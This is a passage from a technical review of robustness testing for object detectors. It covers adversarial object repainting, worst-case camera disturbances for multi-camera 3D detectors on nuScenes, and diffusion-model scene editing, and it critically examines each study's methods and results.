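| Unrestricted appearance search | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| Most damaging single template | 46.2 | 66.8 | 39.2 |
| Mixtures of random templates | 46.5 | 67.1 | 39.2 |
| Mixtures, with position | 46.7 | 67.3 | 39.4 |
| Two objects, with position | 46.9 | 67.4 | 39.8 |
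| Two objects, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |

The unrestricted search, which only capped how far the appearance numbers could move, produced training images that made the detector worse than the control on all three sets. Shetty and colleagues attributed this to unrealistic objects. Training images restricted to mixtures of random templates made the detector slightly better than the control on all three sets.

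Repeating the search against each retrained detector gave the best results in the table. The paper reports gains of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8 points over the original detector. The gains over the control are 0.9, 0.8 and 2.0 points, so more than a third of the 1.3-point gain on VOC could have come from extra training. The four rounds of search and retraining may also have involved more training than the control received.

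AutoAugment, an existing method that applies general changes such as colour shifts to whole images and does not target the detector's mistakes, scored 47.0, 67.6 and 40.4. Adding altered objects to AutoAugment raised the scores to 47.8, 68.1 and 41.5, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

All of these scores come from real photographs. The researchers never report how the retrained detectors did on repainted objects, either the original 37,000 images or new ones from a fresh search, so it is unknown how much of the 18.8-point loss retraining recovered. The closest evidence comes from the real objects in the human study. Shetty and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 20 points on the least typical of these objects and by about 5 on those rated 4, though again few objects had very low ratings.

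Training on pixel perturbations brought no comparable benefit. The detector scored 46.3 on COCO, 66.8 on VOC and 38.4 on UnRel, close to the control. Jain and colleagues likewise found that training on them didn't prepare SqueezeDet for altered scenes.

### Driving images

BDD100K contains 100,000 street scenes recorded from cars in American cities. Shetty and colleagues retrained a detector on these scenes with altered objects and tested it on BDD100K and on D2-City, a set of dashcam images from Chinese cities.

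| Training | BDD100K | D2-City |
|---|---|---|
| Control: more training on real images | 50.7 | 34.7 |
| Appearance, λ = 0.5 | 50.8 | 34.6 |
| Appearance, λ = 1 | 51.4 | 35.1 |
| Appearance and position, λ = 1 | 51.2 | 35.0 |

The best version gained 0.7 points on the American scenes and 0.4 on the Chinese ones. Both gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so chance could explain much of them. The paper also doesn't break the results down by class to show whether detection of traffic lights or pedestrians improved. The researchers made no adversarial test set from BDD100K, so we can't assume that a driving detector would suffer the large losses seen on COCO.

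The setting of λ mattered because BDD100K has only ten classes, and they look very different from one another, so making the detector mistake one for another took drastic, unrealistic repainting. With λ = 1 the search optimised only for hiding the object, and the results looked more natural. The synthesiser was trained on COCO, which includes every BDD100K class except "rider".

Moving objects as well as repainting them helped on COCO but not on BDD100K. For BDD100K, the researchers recommend leaving objects in place because street scenes are more structured. Position can still matter a lot when testing for failures. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted generated objects at random places on the road and tested detectors that search for objects named in text. The detectors repeatedly missed objects in the same regions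 of the image, and an object's location seemed to influence detection more than what the object was.

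## Worst-case camera disturbances for multi-camera 3D detectors

Many automated cars carry several cameras, and a change of light or a knock to the vehicle can affect all of them at once. RoboBEV measures average-case robustness by applying preset disturbances to detectors that combine six cameras. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead searched for the shifts, colour changes and blurs that degrade such detectors most.

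### Placing objects on a map of the ground

A bird's-eye-view detector has to work out how far away each object is, which a single image doesn't show directly. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *BEVDet*, described one that works in four stages:

1. A network turns each of the six images into features.
2. For every location in an image, the detector estimates how likely each distance from 1 to 60 metres is. It then uses the camera's calibration, the numbers that describe how the camera projects the world onto its image, to place the features in space, and flattens them into a map of the ground.
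3. A second network processes the map.
4. A final stage returns three-dimensional boxes with a position, size, orientation and speed.

Other detectors, such as DETR3D, PETR and PolarFormer, start from a set of candidate objects and gather the image features that belong to each, without explicitly estimating distances. They still rely on the calibration to connect pixels with positions on the ground.

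The nuScenes dataset supplies both the images and the usual scores for these detectors. Its metric matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, not by IoU, because a small error in position leaves a small object with no overlap (*nuScenes*, 2019). If a pedestrian's box is 0.6 metres wide and the detector places it 0.7 metres to the side, the IoU is zero, although the detector has found the pedestrian. Under the nuScenes rule, the box fails at a threshold of 0.5 metres but counts at 1, 2 and 4 metres. mAP is the mean of average precision over these four thresholds and ten classes.

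The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which RoboBEV also uses, combines mAP with five kinds of error, measured on the matched boxes:

NDS = [5 × mAP + sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

A detector with an mAP of 0.40 and errors of 0.7, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 has an NDS of (2.0 + 2.5) / 10 = 0.45. Half of the score depends only on the quality of matched boxes, so a detector that misses nearly every object can still have an NDS well above zero. mAP shows missed objects more clearly.

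### Three disturbances and their limits

Wang and colleagues give each camera its own settings, so there are six times as many parameters as for a single image. The table shows the limits in their benchmark.

| Disturbance | Permitted range for each camera | Parameters for six cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and shift | up to 10% in size and 10% in position, horizontally and vertically | 24 |
| Colour | hue ±54°, saturation × 0.7 to 1.3, brightness ±0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 18 |
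| Motion blur | a 9-pixel blur at any angle, evenly spread or weighted towards one end | 12 |

The colour changes should leave the labels valid. A hue shift of 54° can turn a red car yellow, but none of the ten nuScenes classes depends on colour. Setting the changes separately for each camera makes the test harsher than most real events, because low light or a new type of camera would usually affect all six images in a similar way.

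Scaling and shifting raise a problem with the calibration. A camera places an object sideways according to this rule:

sideways position = (pixel column − centre column) × distance / focal length

Suppose the image is 1,600 pixels wide and the focal length is 1,250 pixels. A 10% shift is then 160 pixels, and a detector that follows its calibration exactly would misplace an object at a distance of 20 metres by 160 × 20 / 1,250 = 2.56 metres. It would miss the object at three of the four thresholds.

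Wang and colleagues justify these changes on the grounds that a carmaker might fit different cameras from those that recorded the training data. But a carmaker would normally supply the new cameras' calibration too, and the paper doesn't mention updating it. The test therefore seems closer to the case of a camera knocked about 7 degrees out of line without anyone noticing. That can happen, but a low score may be due more to the wrong calibration than to any weakness in recognising objects.

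### A smoother target than mAP

The search needs a score that shows whether a new setting is slightly worse for the detector than the last one. mAP is poorly suited to this because it changes in jumps. If a disturbance moves a predicted box from 0.6 to 0.9 metres away from the true object, the box still matches at the 1, 2 and 4 metre thresholds, so mAP stays the same even though the prediction is worse.

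Wang and colleagues replace mAP with a surrogate objective, a substitute that is easier to optimise:

search score = sum over true objects of min(distance to the nearest predicted box of the same class, τ)

The cut-off τ is the distance beyond which an object counts as missed. Here is an invented case with three objects and τ = 2 metres:

| Setting | Distances in metres | Objects matched | Search score |
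|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.3, 1.2, 5.0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| First disturbance | 0.9, 1.8, 5.0 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Second disturbance | 1.5, 2.3, 5.0 | 1 | 5.5 |

The first disturbance doesn't change the number of matches, but the higher search score shows that the detector is closer to losing an object. The cut-off stops the search from needlessly moving a box that is already too far away. In tests on five detectors, the number of matched objects fell substantially as the search score rose.

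The surrogate leaves out confidence and false detections, both of which affect mAP. A disturbance that fills the map with false boxes would lower mAP, but it might also lower the search score, because some of those boxes would be near real objects. The search may therefore miss settings that would lower mAP further.

Wang and colleagues added the classification score to the objective and found no improvement in seven of eight comparisons. But they judged the result mainly by the number of matches, which doesn't depend on how detections are ranked by confidence, so the experiment couldn't show whether the addition would have lowered mAP.

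### Dividing the space of settings

The search method, SimpleDIRECT, is a simplified form of an algorithm from 1993 called DIRECT. Like VATLD's search, it needs only the detector's output. It treats the permitted settings as a box with one side for each parameter and proceeds as follows:

1. The program tests the setting at the centre of the box. For colour, scale and shift, this is the unaltered image.
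2. Along each of the box's longest sides, it tests two more settings, one on either side of the centre.
3. It cuts the box into thirds along those sides, so that every tested setting lies at the centre of its own smaller box. The most damaging settings get the largest boxes, which leaves more room to explore around them.
4. It selects up to three boxes to divide next and returns to step 2.

To select the boxes, the program first keeps the most damaging box of each size, provided that it could plausibly beat the best result so far. If more than three remain, it ranks them by an estimate of what they might contain:

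potential = search score at the centre + 0.5 × size of the box × steepest slope measured there

A box with a search score of 40, a size of 1/3 and a slope of 12 has a potential of 42. Another with a score of 41, a size of 1/9 and a slope of 9 has a potential of 41.5, so the program ranks the first box higher although its centre is less damaging. The program selects the two boxes with the highest potential and always adds the largest remaining box, so it eventually explores every region.

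Wang and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per frame when comparing search methods and at most 2,500 in their benchmark. One query means running the detector on one altered set of six images. The first division for scale and shift takes 48 queries, two for each of the 24 parameters. Testing every combination of just three values per parameter would take 531,441 queries for blur, 387 million for colour and 282 billion for scale and shift.

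### Random, fixed and optimised disturbances on the same frames

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on five frames, using PETR with two backbones, ResNet-50 and VoVNet. The table gives the mean number of objects that PETR still matched, so lower values mean more damage. "Fixed" means every parameter is at the high or low end of its range. Random search and the optimised searches each used up to 2,000 queries.

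| Method | ResNet-50: colour | ResNet-50: scale and shift | ResNet-50: blur | VoVNet: colour | VoVNet: scale and shift | VoVNet: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Fixed, high end | 28.8 | 19.2 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 13.4 | 30.4 |
| Fixed, low end | 23.4 | 21.4 | 36.2 | 27.2 | 23.4 | 31.0 |
| Random search | 24.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 | 27.6 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
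| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 | 15.6 | 23.2 | 24.8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| SimpleDIRECT | 23.2 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 26.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

The VoVNet version still matched at least 30 objects under a fixed blur but only 7 under the worst blur that SimpleDIRECT found, so testing with the fixed blur alone would have badly overstated its robustness. Most of that difference comes from trying many settings rather than from how the algorithm chooses them, because random search already lowered the number to 9.8. For scale and shift with ResNet-50, however, random search found nothing more damaging than the fixed settings, while SimpleDIRECT found a clearly more damaging disturbance.

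For colour, the simplest test, a fixed low-end setting, did almost as much damage as SimpleDIRECT. With ResNet-50, it left 23.4 matches, compared with 23.2 after the search. Wang and colleagues found that brightness had the most influence of the three colour parameters, which may be why one uniform setting works so well. With only five frames, differences of one or two matches may not hold elsewhere.

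On average, SimpleDIRECT took 8 to 10 minutes and Bayesian optimisation took 29 to 55 minutes. Bayesian optimisation found much more damaging colours, so SimpleDIRECT's result for colour is not the worst case.

### Ten models, with and without disturbances

For the main benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran SimpleDIRECT on every frame of the nuScenes mini validation set. They don't give the set's size, but it has two 20-second scenes with about 40 labelled frames each, or about 80 frames. The table shows mAP for nine of the ten models.

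| Model | Clean | Colour | Scale and shift | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 0.429 | 0.329 | 0.119 | 0.272 |
| PETR, VoVNet 1600 | 0.380 | 0.184 | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 | 0.367 | 0.282 | 0.149 | 0.229 |
| ORA3D | 0.359 | 0.276 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| PETR, VoVNet 800 | 0.341 | 0.155 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| BEVFormer, base | 0.319 | 0.187 | 0.131 | 0.180 |
| DETR3D | 0.313 | 0.227 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
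| BEVDet | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | 0.298 | 0.095 | 0.113 | 0.104 |

PETR with VoVNet 1600, PolarFormer with ResNet-101 and ORA3D have similar clean scores, between 0.359 and 0.380. Under blur, PETR loses 76% of its mAP, ORA3D 45% and PolarFormer 38%. PETR falls from second to eighth among the ten models. A developer who chose it for its clean score would get one of the models most sensitive to blur.

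PETR with VoVNet 800 does even worse, dropping from 0.341 to 0.010. The numbers 800 and 1600 are presumably input image widths in pixels. If the program blurs the image after resizing it, a 9-pixel blur covers twice as much of the scene at a width of 800 as at 1600, which could explain part of the difference between the two versions. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they apply the blur before or after resizing.

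PolarFormer has the best scores under colour changes and blur. Wang and colleagues suggest that its polar coordinates may help. *PolarFormer* (2022) describes a map of the ground that follows the geometry of the camera's view, using distance and angle from the car instead of a square grid. But PolarFormer's advantage is smallest when the search changes the geometry, which is where it should be clearest if the coordinates were the reason. There, the ResNet-101 version leads BEVFormer by only 0.018, and the VoVNet version falls behind DETR3D.

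The VoVNet version may also have had an unfair advantage. It is one of two models retrained for RoboBEV because of leaked test data. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* reports an NDS of 0.456 for the retrained version on the full validation set. Wang and colleagues report 0.562 on that set, so they probably used the original. The ResNet-101 version doesn't have this problem, and it still beats ORA3D and both VoVNet versions of PETR under every disturbance.

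### BEVDet's three zeros

BEVDet's mAP and NDS are both 0.000 under all three disturbances, but a detector can score zero on both and still find a few objects of every class. The nuScenes rules set a class's AP to zero if the detector never reaches 10% recall and 10% precision on it, and they set all five errors to 1 if recall stays below 10%. The result is still extreme, since PETR with VoVNet 800, the next worst under blur, had an NDS of 0.081.

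Wang and colleagues contrast these zeros with BEVDet's "considerable resistance" to random corruptions in RoboBEV, but RoboBEV's own results don't support that description. Xie and colleagues found that four versions of BEVDet kept only 46% to 56% of their clean NDS on average, compared with 71% for DETR3D, and had larger corruption errors than most other models. The four versions still scored well above zero on average, with an NDS of 0.21 to 0.26 under random motion blur.

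Wang and colleagues suggest that BEVDet collapsed because its data augmentation may have made it less reliable. During training, Huang and colleagues flip, crop and rotate the images, correcting the calibration each time so that objects keep their true positions. They also flip, scale and rotate the map of the ground together with the correct boxes. A detector trained this way might learn to rely completely on its calibration, and would then misplace everything when an image shifts and the calibration doesn't. This could explain the zero under scale and shift, but not obviously the zeros under colour and blur. Wang and colleagues didn't train BEVDet without the augmentation to test their explanation.

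A fault in the test program could produce the same result. BEVDet uses 704 by 256 pixel images, which are smaller than those most of the other models use, and needs them in a particular format. If the program passed the altered images on in the wrong format, BEVDet would fail under any disturbance, however mild. It would help to check that running images through the whole program with every disturbance set to zero gives the clean mAP of 0.300, and that the score falls gradually as the limits widen. Wang and colleagues report neither check for BEVDet, and their plots of damage against strength cover five other models. They also don't cite an independent reproduction. The zeros are weak grounds for rejecting BEVDet until someone confirms them.

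### From 300 frames to 6,019

The full nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes with 6,019 labelled frames. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports roughly 122,000 objects within range in the set. At nearly 10 minutes per frame, running the search on every frame for one disturbance and one model would take about 40 days on the researchers' single graphics card.

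They searched only the 1st and 21st frames of each scene, 300 frames in total, and reused each result on the frames that followed. Reusing results is also more realistic in one respect, because a misaligned camera stays misaligned from one frame to the next. For comparison, they tried five random settings on every frame and kept the most damaging. The table gives mAP under colour changes, scale and shift, and blur, in that order.

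| Model | Clean | Best of five random settings | Reused search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer small, single frames | 0.132 | 0.122 / 0.112 / 0.120 | 0.007 / 0.006 / 0.007 |
| BEVFormer small, with earlier frames | 0.370 | 0.307 / 0.258 / 0.299 | 0.267 / 0.181 / 0.255 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 0.500 | 0.460 / 0.429 / 0.472 | 0.019 / 0.014 / 0.021 |

Random settings barely affect PolarFormer, while the reused disturbances reduce its mAP to almost zero. However, the random settings took only about 30,000 queries (five on each of 6,019 frames), while the search could have used up to 750,000 if it had the same budget as in the benchmark. Random search with an equal budget on the same 300 frames would have shown how much the search algorithm itself contributes.

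PolarFormer's scores are also hard to reconcile with the benchmark. On the mini set, where every frame had its own search, PolarFormer kept an mAP of 0.329 under colour changes and 0.272 under blur. A disturbance chosen for one frame should normally do less harm to the next 19 than disturbances chosen for each of them, but here PolarFormer's mAP drops to about 0.02. The single-frame BEVFormer also does worse here, with an mAP of 0.007 under colour changes compared with 0.108 on the mini set. The scenes differ, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, and Wang and colleagues don't discuss it.

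The model that uses earlier frames held up far better, and Wang and colleagues suggest that using them may improve robustness, but the evidence from their benchmark is mixed. The small BEVFormer did better with earlier frames under every disturbance, but the base version didn't improve. Its mAP is identical with and without earlier frames under colour changes (0.187) and under scale and shift (0.131), which may be a copying error in the table.

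### Why a stronger search may find worse

A detector's true worst-case score is its lowest score over all permitted settings. A search tests only some of these settings, so it may miss the lowest score. Each mAP in the benchmark is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case score, assuming the test program works correctly.

DIRECT does come with a guarantee that it will eventually find the worst setting, but the guarantee means little at this budget. Wang and colleagues give the following limit on how far the best result can be from the true maximum of the search score:

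gap < K × (T + 1)^(−1/n)

K measures how steeply the search score can change, T is the number of rounds and n is the number of parameters. For scale and shift, n is 24, so even 2,500 rounds would lower this limit by only 28%, and halving it would take about 16.8 million rounds. For blur, which has 12 parameters, halving it would take 4,095 rounds. The real searches had far fewer than 2,500 rounds because each round uses several queries. The guarantee covers the search score rather than mAP, so even an unlimited budget wouldn't establish the lowest mAP.

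Stronger searches have overturned published claims of robustness before. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) re-tested segmentation models trained to resist pixel perturbations, running ten search methods on every image and keeping the most damaging result. One model that labelled 92.8% of pixels correctly on clean Cityscapes images labelled 0.01% correctly under these attacks. No method was the strongest against every model, so testing with only one could have overrated some models and ranked them wrongly.

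The same could happen with bird's-eye-view detectors. Under colour changes, PETR kept 15% fewer matches when Bayesian optimisation searched for the worst case than when SimpleDIRECT did, so a lead like PolarFormer's 0.018 under scale and shift is too small to rely on. A tester can get a tighter bound by running several search methods on each frame, keeping the worst result, and raising the query budget until the scores stop falling. This doesn't prove that no worse disturbance exists, but it is better evidence than a single search that stopped at 2,500 queries.

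## Driving scenes edited by diffusion models

A diffusion model can turn day into night or add a sofa to the road from a short text instruction, whereas the disturbances in Wang and colleagues' benchmark only shift, recolour or blur what a camera recorded. The model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. It makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step, guided by the text. Editing models also take in an existing picture and keep most of it. Testers who use them don't need a formula for fog or a 3D model of every car, but they have less control over what else changes.

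### From an instruction to a labelled scene

Most tests of this kind follow the same steps:

1. The tester chooses a recorded scene that already has labels.
2. The tester states the change, in words or as scene parameters such as the position of a new object.
3. The model edits the image. For a new object it usually regenerates only a masked area, which is called inpainting. For weather or time of day it regenerates the whole picture, with an instruction to leave the objects where they are.
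4. A person or a program discards edits that no longer match the labels.
5. The detector runs on the original and the edited picture.

*SparseWAM* (2026), a study of driving models that predict and plan, ends its editing instructions for night and rain with the words "keeping the layout and all objects unchanged", but warns that edits can still fail silently, for example by changing other vehicles or the road layout. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), an editor instructed to make a cloudy scene sunny also changed the cars' positions and colours. In another case, it left a sunny scene sunny when instructed to make it cloudy. When the weather doesn't change, the labels stay valid, but the detector looks more robust to clouds than it is.

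Some researchers therefore screen scenes both before and after editing. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for planning, puts hazards into nuScenes scenes. A vision-language model, which takes in images and outputs text, first rejects scenes where the hazard wouldn't fit. After the edit, a model checks whether the hazard is plausible, visible and consistent across the cameras.

### Random objects on real roads

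In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues chose 179 images from LostAndFound, a set of street photographs with small objects such as toys on the road. Each image had exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. They used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to replace that object 20 times per scene, with prompts of up to four random dictionary words. They generated each replacement inside an oval based on the old object's box and kept that box as the new object's label.

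This produced 3,580 pictures. The researchers checked them and removed the roughly 1% where the edit had failed, for instance because no object had appeared, which left 3,539 for the results. They did not use a detector to choose the objects, so this is an average-case test.

Four of the five detectors are open-vocabulary, meaning they detect whatever a text prompt names. For each of these, the table gives results with the prompt that worked best on the real photographs. "Strict AP" is AP averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. "Missed" is the share of objects without a matching box at a confidence of 0.1 or more, calculated from the published counts.

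| Detector | AP at IoU 0.5, real / generated | Strict AP, real / generated | Missed, real / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 14% / 16% |
| YOLO-World | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.09 | 26% / 49% |
| OmDet | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.29 / 0.12 | 15% / 25% |
| MDETR | 0.36 / 0.21 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 11% / 37% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 79% / 38% |

At the looser threshold, Grounding DINO found generated objects about as often as real ones, but its strict AP fell by almost two thirds. Mütze and colleagues suggest that the generated objects lack photorealism, though that should also make them harder to find at the looser threshold.

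A more likely cause is that the new objects don't fill the old boxes. If a generated object takes up 80% of its box's width and 80% of its height, a perfect detection has an IoU of 0.64 with the label. That is enough at thresholds of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 but not at the other seven, so a detector that made no errors on such objects would have a strict AP of only 0.3. In a related experiment with a different inpainting procedure, the researchers lowered the IoU threshold to 0.1 because the generated objects were often smaller than their boxes. Drawing new boxes around the generated objects would have removed the problem.

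Faster R-CNN missed 79% of the real objects but only 38% of the generated ones. It was trained on COCO's 80 everyday classes, and the generator may tend to produce objects that resemble them. Generated images can therefore make a test too easy as well as too hard, and a tester who used only these images would have overrated the detector's ability to find real lost cargo.

Some evidence suggests that the generated pictures expose real weaknesses. Mütze and colleagues counted missed objects per scene in four generated versions of the dataset. The counts correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between versions and at 0.44 to 0.61 with misses on the real photographs. A perfect correlation with the real photographs wasn't possible, because each generated version of a scene has 20 objects, while the real scene has only one, which the detector either finds or misses.

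### SEFAR: letting failures choose the next edit

In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) use an editing model to find out which features of a scene disrupt a network's output. They write each test as a requirement with a condition and a consequence. For example, if a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the car must not accelerate. The edits may change anything the condition doesn't mention, such as the vehicle's colour.

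The study tested three networks. One predicts acceleration and steering from images of a simulated town, another finds large rocks in photographs from Mars, and the third is a YOLOv8 object detector for a NASA rover, which has to recognise traffic cones and pedestrians. The requirements don't involve bounding boxes, so the study reports pass rates rather than AP.

For each requirement, the researchers took 100 images on which the network behaved correctly. They tested each feature 1,000 times by running each image through the editor ten times. The driving and rover images came from image generators that the researchers had adapted to each requirement. They generated the rover images because too few recorded images met the conditions.

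A vision-language model then compared each failing picture with its original and described the differences. The program grouped similar descriptions, and the most common ones became the features for the next round. A search that started with "the vehicle in front" moved on to its colour and then to green, blue and teal, although teal wasn't on the researchers' list. The program chose which features to explore based on failures but made random edits within each feature, so the method falls between average-case and worst-case testing.

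| Requirement | What changed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle is green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle is blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle is a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle is a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the lane is clear | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Don't steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
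| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Find large rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

Changing several features at once often hurt performance more than changing one, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments with re-rendered cars. The rover's detector also failed more often after broad changes to the background than after single detailed ones. The green truck was an exception, causing fewer failures than green vehicles in general.

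On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. The researchers left out combinations where the first round found no failures and then concentrated on features that had caused failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the networks would fail in use. They also selected only scenes that the networks handled correctly before editing, so even a harmless change could lower the 100% starting score but not raise it.

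The driving network may fail so often on changed backgrounds because it stops accelerating when a picture looks unfamiliar, whatever the new background contains. This would explain why a changed background often kept the network from accelerating at a green light but never made it accelerate towards a close vehicle.

### How often the condition still held

Mozumder and colleagues used classifiers to check whether the driving and rover edits still met the condition, and a vision-language model to check the Mars edits. The condition held in 91.3% of the driving edits, 95.5% of the rover edits and 99.7% of the Mars edits, or 93.4% on average.

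Classifier errors cause part of the shortfall. The driving classifiers are right 94.5% of the time, so a set of entirely valid images would score about 94.5%. If they are equally accurate on edited images, only 3% to 4% of the driving edits broke the condition. The researchers checked samples by hand only where the scores were lowest, down to 71.4% for edits that changed the density of trees at a green light, and judged those images valid too.

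But they also note that the green light isn't clearly visible in some of the originals. If a network doesn't accelerate because it can't detect the light, the background isn't the cause.

The published procedure keeps edits that fail the check. This matters if invalid edits are concentrated among the failed tests, as wrong labels probably were in Shetty and colleagues' study of repainted objects. At worst, if all the doubtful edits (6.6%) were among the failed tests (16.3%), about two in five failures would be unreliable. Recomputing the failure rates without the doubtful edits would have shown whether they were concentrated among the failures.

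### How well automatic checks agree with people

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) edited images from a driving simulator to test complete driving systems. They used an automatic check based on semantic segmentation to detect edits that changed the content of the scene. To compare the check with human judgement, they asked people to judge 108 pairs of original and edited images, half of which the check had accepted.

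The judges considered three of the accepted edits invalid and 16 of the rejected ones valid. The paper reports these errors as 3% and 18%. Anyone building a test set needs the share of invalid edits among the accepted ones, which is 3 of 54, or about 6%. With so few pairs, the true share could be from about 1% to 15%.

The tester can replace the 16 wrongly rejected edits, but such rejections could make the test set easier than it should be. A segmentation network performs poorly on some of the same scenes as a detector. If it misses a car in dense fog, the check may count the car as removed by the editor and discard a valid, difficult test.

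Checks based on boxes can have the same weakness. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) edits Waymo driving scenes to show fog, midnight, rain and snow, and uses the IoU of bounding boxes to measure whether objects kept their place. If a detector draws the boxes, such a check can reject the scenes where detectors fail. A tester can find out whether this happened by having people look at random samples of both the rejected and the accepted edits.

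### Searching against the detector

Other researchers use the model under test to guide the generator directly. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) keeps a car unchanged and inpaints a new environment around it. Each denoising step uses the detector's error to steer the image towards something the detector gets wrong. This is efficient, but it could also push the generator towards unnatural pixel patterns and away from plausible surroundings.

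*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) presents a method that searches over written edit instructions, such as a new background, weather or material, instead of steering the pixels. The method isn't specific to driving. It runs the vision model on each edited image and uses the outcome to propose the next edit. If a verifier rejects an image because the main object has changed, it returns a sentence describing the problem, which the method takes into account in the next round.

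### Regenerating a scene without changing it

Generators also leave flaws in their images. To control for these flaws, as Jain and colleagues did for their renderer, the tester needs to run the detector on scenes that went through the generator without an intended change.

Suppose a detector has an mAP of 50 on camera images, 41 on the same scenes regenerated in the same weather, and 30 on the scenes regenerated with fog. The generator accounts for 9 of the 20 points lost and the fog for 11, but a developer who hadn't measured the same-weather score would attribute all 20 to the fog.

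The 41 in this example is plausible. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) introduced Dream4Drive, a driving world model (a generator that produces driving video from a description of the scene). The researchers regenerated the whole nuScenes validation set and tested StreamPETR, a detector trained on real images, which kept 82% of its performance. They present this as evidence of precise control over where objects appear, and they didn't filter the videos. For a robustness test, the 18% drop is the effect of the generator alone. An editor that keeps more of the original picture should cause a smaller drop.

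For inserted objects, the matching control is to replace an object with a new version of itself. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that places an object in a given three-dimensional box, both in the camera image and in the data from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses this generator to replace 372 objects in this way, based on a view of the same object from a distant moment in the recording. The detector BEVFusion scored modestly lower on these objects, and in the example shown, its boxes for the untouched objects stayed almost identical.

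Neither Mütze and colleagues nor Mozumder and colleagues ran such a control. Mütze and colleagues compare real and generated objects at the same place, but the object itself changes along with whether it is real or generated. In SEFAR, comparing edits with each other makes up for some of this gap. Green vehicles caused 28 percentage points more failures than blue ones, and the same editor made both, so its general flaws are unlikely to explain the difference. The Mars network passed every test with strong winds and sun glare, which suggests that the editor's traces alone don't make it fail. The 90.3% failure rate for backgrounds has no such comparison.

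A good control for the editor's flaws is an edit that shouldn't matter but is similar in size to the test edit, such as replacing one clear sky with another. Instructing the editor to change nothing isn't enough, because it may return the image almost untouched, without its usual flaws.

Without a control, testers and makers of generators can draw different conclusions from the same result. *AutoAWG* (2026), which changes the weather in driving videos, runs BEVFusion on original and generated frames and treats a small drop in mAP as evidence of a good generator. A tester would take the same drop as evidence of a robust detector. The drop could also be small because the generated rain was too light to affect detection.

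### Do generated pictures predict failures on camera images?

A detector could score perfectly on the control and still treat generated and camera images differently. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compared generated driving images with their real targets for steering, finding the drivable area and finding lane lines. It measured how closely the images matched, whether the network's output stayed the same, and whether the network relied on the same parts of the image. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15%), the images and outputs matched well but the network relied on different parts of the image. That share depends on the thresholds used to define a good match. A network that reaches the right answer from different evidence may react differently when the weather changes.

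*From Filters to VLMs* (2025), which compares ways to remove fog from images, shows that artificial conditions can be misleading. A defogging model trained on the computed fog of Foggy Cityscapes lowered detection mAP on real fog to 35.63, from 37.32 on the untreated images. Generative models trained on neither dataset improved results on both kinds of fog by a similar amount. The fog in Foggy Cityscapes comes from a formula rather than a diffusion model, but a detector could adapt in the same way to the fog that one diffusion model produces.

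Mozumder and colleagues chose one of the top three open-source editors on a public leaderboard, and they expect better models to make more realistic pictures. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that today's failures would also occur on camera images. Mütze and colleagues' plan to place real objects where detectors overlooked generated ones is more convincing.

### Retraining on generated scenes

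Neither study retrained a network on its edited images. Studies that have done so often measure natural accuracy. AutoAWG added generated frames to the nuScenes training images and trained a camera-only BEVFusion, which raised mAP by 1.99 points and NDS by 1.36 on the validation set. The generated frames covered only sunny, rainy and night scenes, to match the conditions in that set, so the gain doesn't show whether the detector would do better in snow or fog.

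Dream4Drive's published class scores show why a control for training time matters here too. Adding 420 generated samples raised AP in all ten classes and increased the mean, calculated from those scores, from 0.361 to 0.401. But a detector trained for longer on real data alone reached a mean of 0.422.

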